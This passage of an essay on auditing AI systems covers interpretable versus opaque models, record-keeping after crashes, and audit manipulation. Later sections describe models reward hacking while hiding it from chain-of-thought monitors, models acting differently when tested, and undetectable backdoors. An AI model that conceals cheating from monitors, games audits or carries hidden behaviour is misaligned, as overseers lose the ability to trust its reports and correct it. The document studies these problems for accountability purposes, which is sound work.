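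Chesterman thinks opaque systems can be acceptable. Regulators approve medicines that do well in clinical trials even when nobody is sure how they work. Physicists have also used opaque simulations. Schliesser's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) describes how the philosopher Paul Humphreys compared early neural networks with Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result by repeated random sampling and were sometimes inscrutable in practice.

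This works when people agree on what counts as a good result. The rules of Go determine who won, and researchers running a trial can count how many patients recovered. Nothing comparable determines whether a prison sentence was right. Chesterman argues that courts and public bodies owe reasons to the people whose rights they decide on, so an opaque system may be the wrong choice for them even if it performs well. He wants any choice of an opaque system to be conscious and informed. His view here is close to Bryson's, but he is concerned with the deployer's decision at least as much as the builder's.

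### How much of a large model researchers can read

Natural opacity might be temporary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's parameters and activations to work out what it is computing. They have found patterns of activity, called features, that correspond to recognisable concepts, and have traced some circuits, the small chains of steps by which features combine to influence an output. *The Inscrutable Intelligence*, an undated online guide from You On AI Field Guide, describes real progress on such pieces but no full account of any model in public use. In 2026, then, an auditor with white-box access to a large language model can find useful evidence inside it, but cannot expect a complete explanation of why it gave a particular answer, let alone of how it will answer other questions.

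As a more modest substitute, AI companies have many of their models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The same network produces both the reasoning and the answer, and according to the guide, the reasoning may be a faithful record of how the model reached its answer, a plausible invention or a deception. A reader cannot tell which from the text alone, so even a perfect log of the reasoning may not explain what the model did.

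### Does accuracy require opacity?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks opaque models are no better for many important decisions, whereas Marwala's argument depends on their being better. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data whose entries mean something to people. By her definition, an interpretable model has a restricted form that lets people follow its reasoning, such as a few rules or a points system like those doctors use.

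Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts consult when deciding on bail, sentences and parole. The company that sells it keeps the formula secret, and calculating the score takes more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues ran a program called CORELS on records from Broward County, Florida, to find a short list of rules that would do the same job. These rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everybody else. On the Broward data, they were about as accurate as COMPAS.

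CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Problems of this kind can be extremely hard to compute, although this one took less than a minute. Interpretable models therefore cost effort and skill, and Rudin admits that many organisations have no analysts who can build them.

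Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers will have at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, then at Dartmouth College, made a similar comparison in 2018. They recruited 400 people online, gave each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, and asked whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. The descriptions included age, sex, charge and criminal record. The volunteers' median accuracy was 62.8%, against 65.2% for COMPAS on the same defendants, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* Dressel and Farid also trained a logistic regression, a statistical formula that adds up weighted inputs, on the seven facts the volunteers saw. A version that used only age and number of previous convictions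 was 67% accurate, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same figures.

| Who or what predicted | Dressel and Farid | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 62.8% | 64% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 65% |
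| Logistic regression, same facts as the volunteers | 66.6% | 68% |
| Logistic regression, age and convictions only | 67% | not reported |

Specialists in criminal risk assessment, including Holsinger and Lowenkamp, objected in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the study gave the volunteers an unfair advantage, because they saw only relevant facts and learned after each guess whether they were right. Lin's team found that these conditions mattered a great deal. When the team asked about arrests for violent crime and gave no feedback, its volunteers were 60% accurate and COMPAS was 89% accurate.

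But the objection concerns people against software. It does not rescue the secret formula from the simple one, which also scored 89%. (Neither should take much credit for that. Only 11% of those defendants were arrested again for a violent crime, so anyone who predicted that nobody would be arrested would also have scored 89%.)

The popular contrast between 2 inputs and 137 can mislead. Holsinger and colleagues note that COMPAS collects many facts about circumstances that can change, but that few of them count towards the risk score. COMPAS also isn't a product of machine learning. Experts designed it, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could follow it well if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that secrecy did not make COMPAS more accurate, but not whether complexity would have.

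Interpretable models sometimes predict as well as more complex ones. Rudin reports that standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predict reoffending about equally well, across many types of crime and definitions of reoffending. In health, *Simple Linear Cancer Risk Prediction Models With Novel Features Outperform Complex Approaches* (2022) found that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, were the most accurate of those it tested. One of its measures was the ratio of the odds of cancer among people in the top 5% of predicted risk to the odds among people in the lower half. This ratio averaged 10.78 for the full linear models and 10.65 for the more complex ones, a difference much smaller than the standard errors. However, Chesterman cites work in which machine learning predicted reoffending better than traditional statistics, with some loss of transparency.

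Two inputs are not always enough. When Lin's team used data from other states and added ten facts about things like employment and drug use, their regression ranked people by risk more accurately and was still a formula that a person could read.

Readability sometimes improves accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, using data that included cable records from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1%. The team gained more from being able to understand the results, which helped them find and correct mistakes in the data.

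These results all concern tables of data, mostly about people. The columns in a table, such as age or previous convictions, are already meaningful descriptions. A model for images or language has to construct its own intermediate descriptions, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and the sense of a word depends on the words around it. Rudin accepts that neural networks brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She argues that designers can still build some of it in without losing accuracy, for example by having the model reason from comparisons with past cases. Interpretability would be useful in medicine. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. For general-purpose chatbots, nobody has yet built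 a readable model of comparable ability.

Marwala's own examples of unexplained decisions are refusals of a loan, a welfare benefit and parole. Such decisions mostly rely on tabular data, where his claim that opacity is structural is weakest. The claim is much stronger for language models.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder rule looks like the better place to start, because it would force organisations to try interpretable models, and without trying them an organisation cannot know whether it gained anything from opacity. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, says that most people who use machine learning never attempt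 an interpretable model.

### Is auditing an AI system like auditing a company?

Bryson compares auditing AI to auditing a company, and the comparison works well for questions about the builders' conduct, even when nobody can read the model. An auditor can establish who approved a model's release and whether the tests took place without knowing what any parameter does. Human decision-makers are opaque too. A lawyer for the state of Wisconsin said of a judge's head that "it's a black box, too" when defending the use of COMPAS in sentencing.

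Marwala admits that human institutions have always been opaque, but argues that someone persistent enough can question a flawed human judgement and get it overturned, whereas a biased system may make millions of decisions a day, far faster than anyone can contest them. Bryson concedes that automation may leave fewer people to call as witnesses, and expects better records to make up for it. Those records may well be enough to establish who approved a system, but they are less useful for explaining to a rejected applicant why it turned them down.

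Companies also control their staff partly through fear of dismissal or prosecution. Bryson herself insists that this cannot work on AI, which has no status or liberty to lose. She sensibly concludes that penalties must fall on the people and companies behind a system. But one ordinary reason for trusting a well-run company's employees therefore doesn't apply to AI.

The comparison is weakest when a system meets situations its makers did not foresee. A shop might test an AI refund agent on 10,000 typical requests, find no failures and keep perfect records. An auditor could then be 95% confident that the agent fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 requests, which still allows for up to about 300 failures in a year with a million requests. This estimate holds only for requests like those in the test. If a customer sends a kind of request nobody thought of, the auditor can confirm from the records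 that the shop followed its procedure, but can learn almost nothing from them about what the agent will do. A human clerk might also get it wrong, but auditors know a lot about how clerks make mistakes, and the shop can ask the clerk what happened.

Kroll replies that nobody sensible demands perfect foresight, and that the law holds doctors to a standard of care even though they cannot foresee every outcome. Builders can consult people who know more about the likely effects. Activists and scholars of journalism, for example, may have found it much more obvious than programmers did that fake news would spread on social media. Builders can also limit what a system is able to do, watch it in use and correct it. The shop could cap refunds at €100 and send anything unusual to a person. Bryson gives the example of driverless cars, whose makers had not foreseen their fatal crashes but had built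 the cars to keep the evidence. In 2018 she wrote that after every fatal crash the world had learned within a week what the car perceived and why it acted as it did.

These replies are convincing about responsibility, because somebody decided to release the agent and set how much money it could hand out, but they are less convincing about assurance. An auditor can easily check the shop's claim that it tested the agent and capped refunds at €100. But no auditor in 2026 could confirm a claim that an agent built on a large language model will never approve a fraudulent refund, however cooperative the shop and however complete its files. The shop did not choose that limit on what anyone can verify, but it did choose to let the agent pay out money despite it, and a court could still ask whether that was negligent.

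## How does a system come to leave no usable record?

Good records would at least let an auditor establish who released the shop's refund agent and what they had tested. Bryson's argument depends on such records, but many organisations don't have them. Suppose a lender's system refuses a loan in March and the applicant complains to a regulator in November. To reconstruct the refusal, the regulator needs records from every stage of the system's life, and those from each stage can be missing for a different reason.

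### From design to complaint

The earliest useful record is a design document that explains what the lender wanted to predict, which data it rejected, and which uses the builders ruled out. Often nobody writes one, or nobody passes it on when the system is adapted for a new use. *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls* (Matthews, 2019) mentions a system for predicting earthquakes that was adapted to predict crime. Unlike an earthquake forecast, a crime forecast can affect the data used for the next one, because police patrol a district in response to the forecast and make arrests there.

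Version-control software can store every change to the code with its author and date. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Human Cooperation*, Bryson also wants the reason for each change recorded and the whole history kept secure. But this history is incomplete evidence if staff can alter a live system without changing its code. Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely, so even a perfect record of Horizon's code might not have explained every shortfall.

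Machine learning needs a fuller record, because the same code produces different models from different data. Bryson's slides also list the data and the model's parameters among the things to log. To repeat a training run, engineers also need its settings and the random numbers it started from. Teams commonly train many candidate models and keep only the best one, which can erase the evidence that a discarded model treated some group badly.

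Updates can then overwrite the model that made the decision. Say the lender rents its model from a supplier, which replaces it in June without changing its name. In November the regulator resubmits the March application and gets an approval. That approval came from the new model, so it isn't reliable evidence of how the old one handled the application in March. Nobody can test the old model unless somebody saved it.

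For each decision, the lender should log the time, the model version, the output and the input exactly as the system received it. Inputs are often wrong. Matthews cites E-Verify, a US government system (not an AI one) that employers use to check whether people may legally work. Between 2006 and 2016, legal workers lost about 130,000 jobs because of its errors and started another 580,000 late.

Organisations delete decision logs early to save space or to protect privacy. Saving space is a poor reason for a lender, since a million decisions at 5 kilobytes each take up 5 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Privacy is a better reason, and European law requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. But a lender that deletes its logs after 90 days, when applicants have years to sue, destroys evidence it could have expected to need. Some laws now set a minimum period for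 keeping logs.

In many systems the software only recommends and a member of staff decides. If the lender stores only the final decision, nobody can later tell whether the employee agreed with the software, overruled it or never looked at the file. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit want emails and staff targets because their case depends on much the same question. A better record would include the software's recommendation, the employee's decision and the employee's reason for every case.

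The last stage is complaints, which may provide the first evidence of a fault that the tests missed. Many of E-Verify's errors went uncorrected because employers never gave workers the chance to contest a provisional finding, so there was no complaint to record. Robodebt led to many complaints and even tribunal rulings, but nobody published the rulings, so each looked like an isolated case.

Even if all these records exist, they may be split among several organisations. The lender has the application, a credit bureau has the applicant's history, a software firm has the model and a cloud company has the server logs. Contracts can restrict access further. Matthews describes "DeWitt clauses", licence terms that try to stop customers from publishing performance tests without the maker's permission.

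Trade secrecy claims have a similar effect, and Matthews gives two cases where they failed. For years, New York City courts denied defence experts the source code of FST, a program that matched crime-scene DNA to suspects. When an expert finally reviewed the code, it was poor and used an undisclosed method that discarded data the defence might have wanted. In Idaho, people who asked why their Medicaid benefits had dropped were told the formula was a trade secret. Forced disclosure revealed wrong input data, undisclosed problems in internal testing, and basic statistical flaws in the formula.

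### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Responsibility tends to disappear along with the records. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability, partly because of the "problem of many hands". The phrase dates from at least 1980, when Dennis Thompson published an article on the moral responsibility of public officials (listed in *The Problem of Many Hands*, an online introduction). When many people contribute to a harm, possibly nobody both caused it and knew enough to deserve the blame. In the lending example, the software firm trained the model on data it didn't collect, the lender chose the cut-off score for a model it didn't build, and the employee followed a recommendation without knowing how the software reached it.

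Records make the problem harder to exploit, but they don't remove it, because a harm can result from ten small decisions that were each reasonable. If the software firm had warned the lender in writing that the model was unreliable for self-employed applicants, and the lender used it on them anyway, most people could easily assign the blame. Without that warning, each company can blame the other. Nissenbaum also listed the habits of treating bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer, and companies' ability to own software without being liable for it.

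When an automated system fails, the blame sometimes falls wrongly on a human operator who had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the system and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the front page of the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. It came out later that the filters behind the original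 blockage had repeatedly caused trouble and that managers had ignored the problem.

Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to blaming them alone when designers had withheld information they needed and managers had cut corners on maintenance. Elish sees a danger of the same mistake in the case of a pedestrian killed in Arizona in March 2018 by a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors later decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver, who prosecutors said had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its weak safety procedures.

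Poor records make this outcome more likely. Investigators can usually find out quickly who was driving and whether they were on the phone, but the evidence about designers and managers is in company files. Subpostmasters who used the Post Office's Horizon system took the blame for years for the same reason.

Good records can also count against the operator. A reader commenting on Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) noted that, according to data reported from the car, the driver in a recent Tesla crash had floored the accelerator and was doing 73 miles per hour in a residential area. If those data are accurate, it would be hard to call that driver a scapegoat.

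### How quickly do the facts of a crash come out?

Bryson's claim in 2018 that the world had known the facts of every "driverless" death within a week was too generous even then. After the Uber crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board took 67 days to publish a preliminary account of what the car had detected. The software had classified the pedestrian first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. The account took this long even though cars should be a favourable case for Bryson, since they carry sensors and computers and the industry is heavily regulated.

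Two later crashes had worse outcomes. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He looked away to retrieve a dropped phone, and the car hit a parked truck and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

Within about three minutes of the crash, according to Electrek (2025), the car had packed its video and sensor data into one file, called a collision snapshot, and sent it to Tesla's server. After the server confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard for Teslas. Data in a file marked this way often survives until the computer overwrites it.

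*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a *Washington Post* report by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes what happened to the two copies. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's Autopilot computer and its screen unit to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data from the screen unit and told the investigator that it was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew that testimony when it found evidence that he had. Switching the computer on could have let an automatic update overwrite the snapshot.

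Tesla told the families' lawyers for years that it did not have the data. In 2024 the lawyers got the computer back from the police and hired a hacker known as greentheonly. Five and a half years after the crash, he searched a copy of the computer's memory and within minutes found key crash data, along with proof that Tesla's server had received the snapshot.

Tesla then said that the data had been on its servers all along, although an Autopilot engineer had testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" that copy. Tesla's lawyer called the company's conduct "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Electrek calls it deception. Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data.

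The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and had planned a path through the parked truck. At the reported speed of 62 miles per hour, a car covers 116 feet in 1.3 seconds. The two sides still disputed who was to blame. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, and the plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla owed $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025). Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026).

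Autopilot requires a human driver, so Bryson could fairly say that the crash was not a test of driverless cars. The other crash, which was such a test, happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

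Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, and they had video of it. They met regulators that day and planned to play the video rather than describe it, according to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. A poor internet connection interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits eleven days later. The law firm blamed bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. But Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the federal road safety agency. In 2024 it admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine.

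Both cars kept the evidence, so Bryson was right about what engineers can build. But the only people who could easily read it worked for a company that might have to pay damages because of it. Robohub's *Robust and transparent governance is key to building trust in driverless cars* describes a hypothetical arrangement that would fix this. After a crash, the manufacturer would have to give independent investigators unlimited access to technical data, the car's logs would be in a standard format that the investigators' own software could read, and they would report within days. Tesla owners seem to be moving further from that arrangement: greentheonly told the *Post* that Tesla has tightened its controls and that he could no longer extract the data from a new crash.

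### A model's written reasoning

A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers produces a record that no car or credit score has. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair a program until it passes its tests. An ordinary log shows that the tests passed. In the written reasoning, an auditor may also find that the agent considered disabling them. That would be reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, gives an example in which a model's written reasoning revealed reward hacking while it was repairing a small code repository. The paper argues that checking agents' actions by hand, until then the only general defence, is unlikely to keep up as the agents' work gets more complex.

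Penalising a model in training whenever it writes about cheating may hide the cheating without reducing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which Google did this by accident. The model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often, so anyone who read only its reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working. But features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

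If the 26% is a fair measure of the shortcuts themselves, then every 100 at the start of training became 126 by the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention fewer of its shortcuts, though it comes from very few runs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

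A model's written reasoning may become misleading even if developers don't deliberately shape it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on openly available models that learned to cheat during training. Some runs included a common penalty for drifting far from the model's original behaviour. The penalty did not target talk of cheating, yet in these runs the models learned to cheat while writing as though they were really solving the problem.

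Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, warned that this could make monitoring difficult or impossible. Developers would then be giving up a record they already have, which is a much clearer case of choosing opacity than failing to understand a neural network.

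For now, auditors should treat an agent's written reasoning as evidence that may be incomplete or wrong. It can reveal things that nothing else would, and an admission of wrongdoing in it deserves attention, but the absence of one proves little. Auditors should compare the reasoning with a separate log of what the agent did, such as the commands it ran and the files it changed. Agents can produce far more reasoning and log entries than any person could read.

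### The minimum

Published standards are fairly consistent about what to keep. In principles issued in 2017 and summarised by Matthews, the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, asks organisations to record models, algorithms, data and decisions so that someone can audit them if harm is suspected. It also asks them to describe how they collected the training data and to document their tests. The catalogue of security controls for computer systems from NIST, the US standards agency, has more precise requirements for individual log entries. Each entry must establish what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and who was involved. NIST also wants organisations to protect logs from tampering and keep them long enough for later investigations.

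Combined with Bryson's list and applied to the lender, these standards suggest the following minimum:

- a design document that states the system's purpose and limits, and who approved its release
- every change to the code, with its author, date and reason
- a saved copy of each model version used on real applicants, with its training data or a precise description of them, its settings and its test results
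- for each decision, the time, the input, the model version and the output
- any human override, with the person's name and reason
- every complaint, and what the lender did about it
- a copy of all this that the people it might embarrass cannot alter or delete, kept for at least as long as applicants have to sue

A regulator can test such records in an afternoon by picking an old refusal at random and running the saved input through the saved model. A conventional credit model should give the same score. A language model's answers can vary by chance, so the regulator would have to run the case many times and count the refusals.

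## Can a system pass an audit that it should fail?

A regulator who reruns a refused loan application relies on the lender to supply the applicant's real data and the model that made the decision. The lender could instead supply substitutes that produce a more acceptable result. Audit manipulation means showing an auditor behaviour, data or explanations that differ from those of the system in real use, and at least one very large company has admitted to it.

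Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years when they should have failed, though no AI was involved. From 2009 the company sold cars in the United States with software that recognised official tests and kept pollution low only while they lasted. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagens on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and one of them emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The researchers published their results in 2014, regulators followed them up, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what it had done. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The laboratory measurements had been accurate, so more precise instruments would not have exposed the fraud. The road measurements did because the software did not recognise those conditions as a test.

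Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs a public library of the advertisements on its platforms, and regulators search it for scams. In 2025 Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were searching for, repeatedly run the same searches, and deleted the scam advertisements it found. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) says that Meta thereby avoided a crackdown without the cost of checking its advertisements systematically. The deletions protected people from those scams, but regulators could no longer learn much from their searches about the other advertisements that people in Japan were seeing.

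Audits can also mislead when nobody means to deceive. Facebook once gave researchers data with errors serious enough to undermine published studies, and it changed its feed algorithm without notice during a study of political polarisation. Goyal and colleagues cite research which found that language models can often distinguish tests from real use. A model might therefore behave better during an audit than afterwards, even if its provider did not arrange this.

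### Four altered answers

In the lender's files, the model approved 60% of the 200 sampled applicants in group A and 48% of the 200 in group B. Suppose the rule allows a gap of up to 0.10. The lender's gap is 0.12, so it should fail. Godinot and colleagues give the smallest number of answers that a provider would have to falsify in order to pass:

altered answers ≥ (true gap − allowed gap) × size of the smaller group

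To pass, the gap in approval rates has to shrink from 12 percentage points to 10. Changing one answer moves the approval rate of a group of 200 by half a point, so four false answers in 400 can turn a fail into a pass, since (0.12 − 0.10) × 200 = 4.

The formula uses the smaller group because each answer counts for more in that group. If only 40 of the 400 applicants belonged to group B, a single false answer could be enough to pass the audit. Auditors should therefore sample equal numbers from each group where they can and be suspicious of a very narrow pass. A lender with a true gap of 0.30 would have to falsify at least 40 answers, which is harder to conceal.

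One defence is to include control questions, for which the auditor already knows what the system really decided. Some applicants may have kept their decision letters, for example. If the provider altered m of n answers and cannot tell the controls from the rest, the chance that k controls expose at least one alteration is

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

If the lender alters 4 of 400 answers and the auditor has 50 controls, the chance of catching the lender is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If the lender could recognise one control in five and answer it honestly, the chance would fall to about 33%. To be 95% sure of catching the lender, the auditor would have to know the true decision for more than half of the 400 applicants, and would then have little need for the lender's answers.

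A 39% chance of detection gives the auditor poor assurance, but it may still deter the lender from falsifying answers. If passing is worth €1 million to the lender and the fine for falsifying answers is €3 million, the expected fine is about €1.2 million, which is more than the lender would gain by passing. This assumes that a regulator would treat a single mismatch as fraud, but it might be a clerical error, and the lender would claim that it was.

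### The limits of sampling

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot et al., 2024) shows that if a model can produce any pattern of answers on the data, no black-box auditing strategy beats random sampling, even one that chooses each question based on the previous answers. An auditor cannot infer such a model's answer about one applicant from its answer about another. Large neural networks come close to this flexibility because they can memorise arbitrary answers.

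A simple model is easier to audit. If the auditor knows that the lender uses a points system with five inputs, they can work out roughly how many points each input is worth from a modest number of well-chosen questions. They can then predict most of the other answers and notice any that don't fit. This is another reason to use Rudin's readable models in lending. The theorem also doesn't make random sampling any less accurate. If the lender answers honestly, the auditor can use 400 randomly chosen files to estimate the true gap to within about 10 percentage points, whatever kind of model made the decisions.

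An honest audit can still go out of date. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how unfair a certified model could become if the company later changed its decisions wherever the auditor had not looked. In the worst case the gap grows by at least

(N − B) / s_max

B is the number of decisions the auditor checked, and s_max is the number of people in the larger group. N is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if the company reversed them, namely the refusals in the favoured group and the approvals in the other.

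Suppose a model decides on 1,000 applicants in two groups of 500. It approves 270 people in the favoured group and 250 in the other, so the gap in approval rates is 0.04. The 230 refusals in the favoured group and 250 approvals in the other give N = 480. If the auditor checks B = 400 decisions, the gap can grow by (480 − 400) / 500 = 0.16. A model certified with a gap of 0.04 could end up with a gap of 0.20.

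Even that result depends on the auditor using all 400 checks on the 480 decisions most open to abuse. If the auditor picked 400 decisions at random, only about 192 of those 480 would be checked, and the gap could reach about 0.62. Verma and colleagues also considered auditors whose sample must have nearly the same gap as the whole population, as a fair-minded auditor would want. This requirement weakens the guarantee further, because the auditor has to use some checks on decisions that the company would never want to change.

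The formula applies to a company with unlimited computing power and a model that can give any answer to anybody. When the researchers tried ordinary models on three public datasets, the gaps grew by less than the theory allows, and by even less when the auditor checked more decisions. A real lender would also lose money by refusing people it expected to repay. More plausibly, a lender might tone down a profitable but biased model for the audit and restore it later. The formula also assumes that the auditor comes only once. If the auditor can return unannounced with a new random sample, the lender cannot know which decisions to leave alone.

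### Hidden behaviour that testing cannot find

Random samples give good estimates of averages but can easily miss something that happens once in a million cases. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can give it hidden behaviour that no feasible test will reveal. They also proved that, for some kinds of model, this holds even if the auditor has every weight and all the training data.

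The theorem assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography relies on similar assumptions. The result for black-box auditors applies to any classifier. The stronger result, for auditors who can see everything, covers two fairly simple kinds of model and does not extend to the large language models behind chatbots.

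Goldwasser and colleagues studied models that a customer pays someone else to train, and they call their findings "decisive negative results towards current forms of accountability". This is fair if the customer wants to test a finished model from an untrusted supplier for every possible fault. It doesn't apply to the lender's approval rates, because the hidden behaviour must be extremely rare among ordinary inputs to escape testing. A gap of 0.12 among ordinary applicants cannot be hidden in this way. The theorem matters most for claims that something will never happen, such as a claim that a model will never approve a fraudulent application.

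The theorem also describes only what a skilled and dishonest trainer could do, not how many real systems contain such behaviour. The Dutch risk model, Robodebt and Horizon escaped scrutiny for years without anything so sophisticated, because officials and companies kept the records to themselves. A model would have cryptographically protected behaviour only if somebody deliberately put it there. To that extent the theorem supports Bryson, who holds that a system nobody can audit is the result of somebody's choice or carelessness.

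More recently, Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that hidden behaviour cannot have this kind of protection if it enters a model only through the labels on its training examples, as it does in most research on language models. A defender with full access to the model can work out what triggers the behaviour, given as many labelled examples of it as the attacker used. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no hidden behaviour that both worked for the attacker and evaded the defender. But an auditor who has never seen the behaviour may not have any labelled examples to work from.

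Inspecting a finished model might not reveal what it contains, so the auditor needs evidence of how it was made. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a supplier could prove to its customer that it followed an agreed training procedure exactly, including the random numbers used to start training. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than training alone. The method also suits only customers who know what they want to train and just rent the computers. A lender that buys a model because it lacks the expertise to build one has no agreed procedure to check, but it can still insist on the training records and on a contract that makes the supplier liable for anything planted in the model.

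The older theorems about undecidability, which people sometimes cite to argue that AI cannot be audited, matter little in practice. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, and in 1953 Henry Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. These results rule out a single method that works on all programs, but an auditor has to check only one program, which its builders may have designed to be checkable. The theorems also concern programs that might run for ever, whereas a credit model does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops.

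An auditor could therefore, in principle, try every possible input to a credit model, but there can be too many to try in practice. A model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible cases, which a computer can check quickly, but one with 300 has more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe. An AI agent that can write and run other programs is closer to what Turing had in mind, though its operator can still limit how long it runs.

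A user may be able to remove hidden behaviour without being able to detect it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there were none. Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The u cancels out, and the program never has to add x and y directly. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this 101 times with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer, it will be wrong about 1% of the time.

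The researchers proved that similar methods work for some machine-learning models without access to the models' insides, provided the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, such as a weighted sum, a polynomial or a short decision tree. Creditworthiness may be close enough to a weighted sum, but then the lender could probably build its own readable model instead of using the supplier's. The proofs do not cover answers in ordinary language, and the researchers describe their paper as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real systems.

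### What deeper access buys

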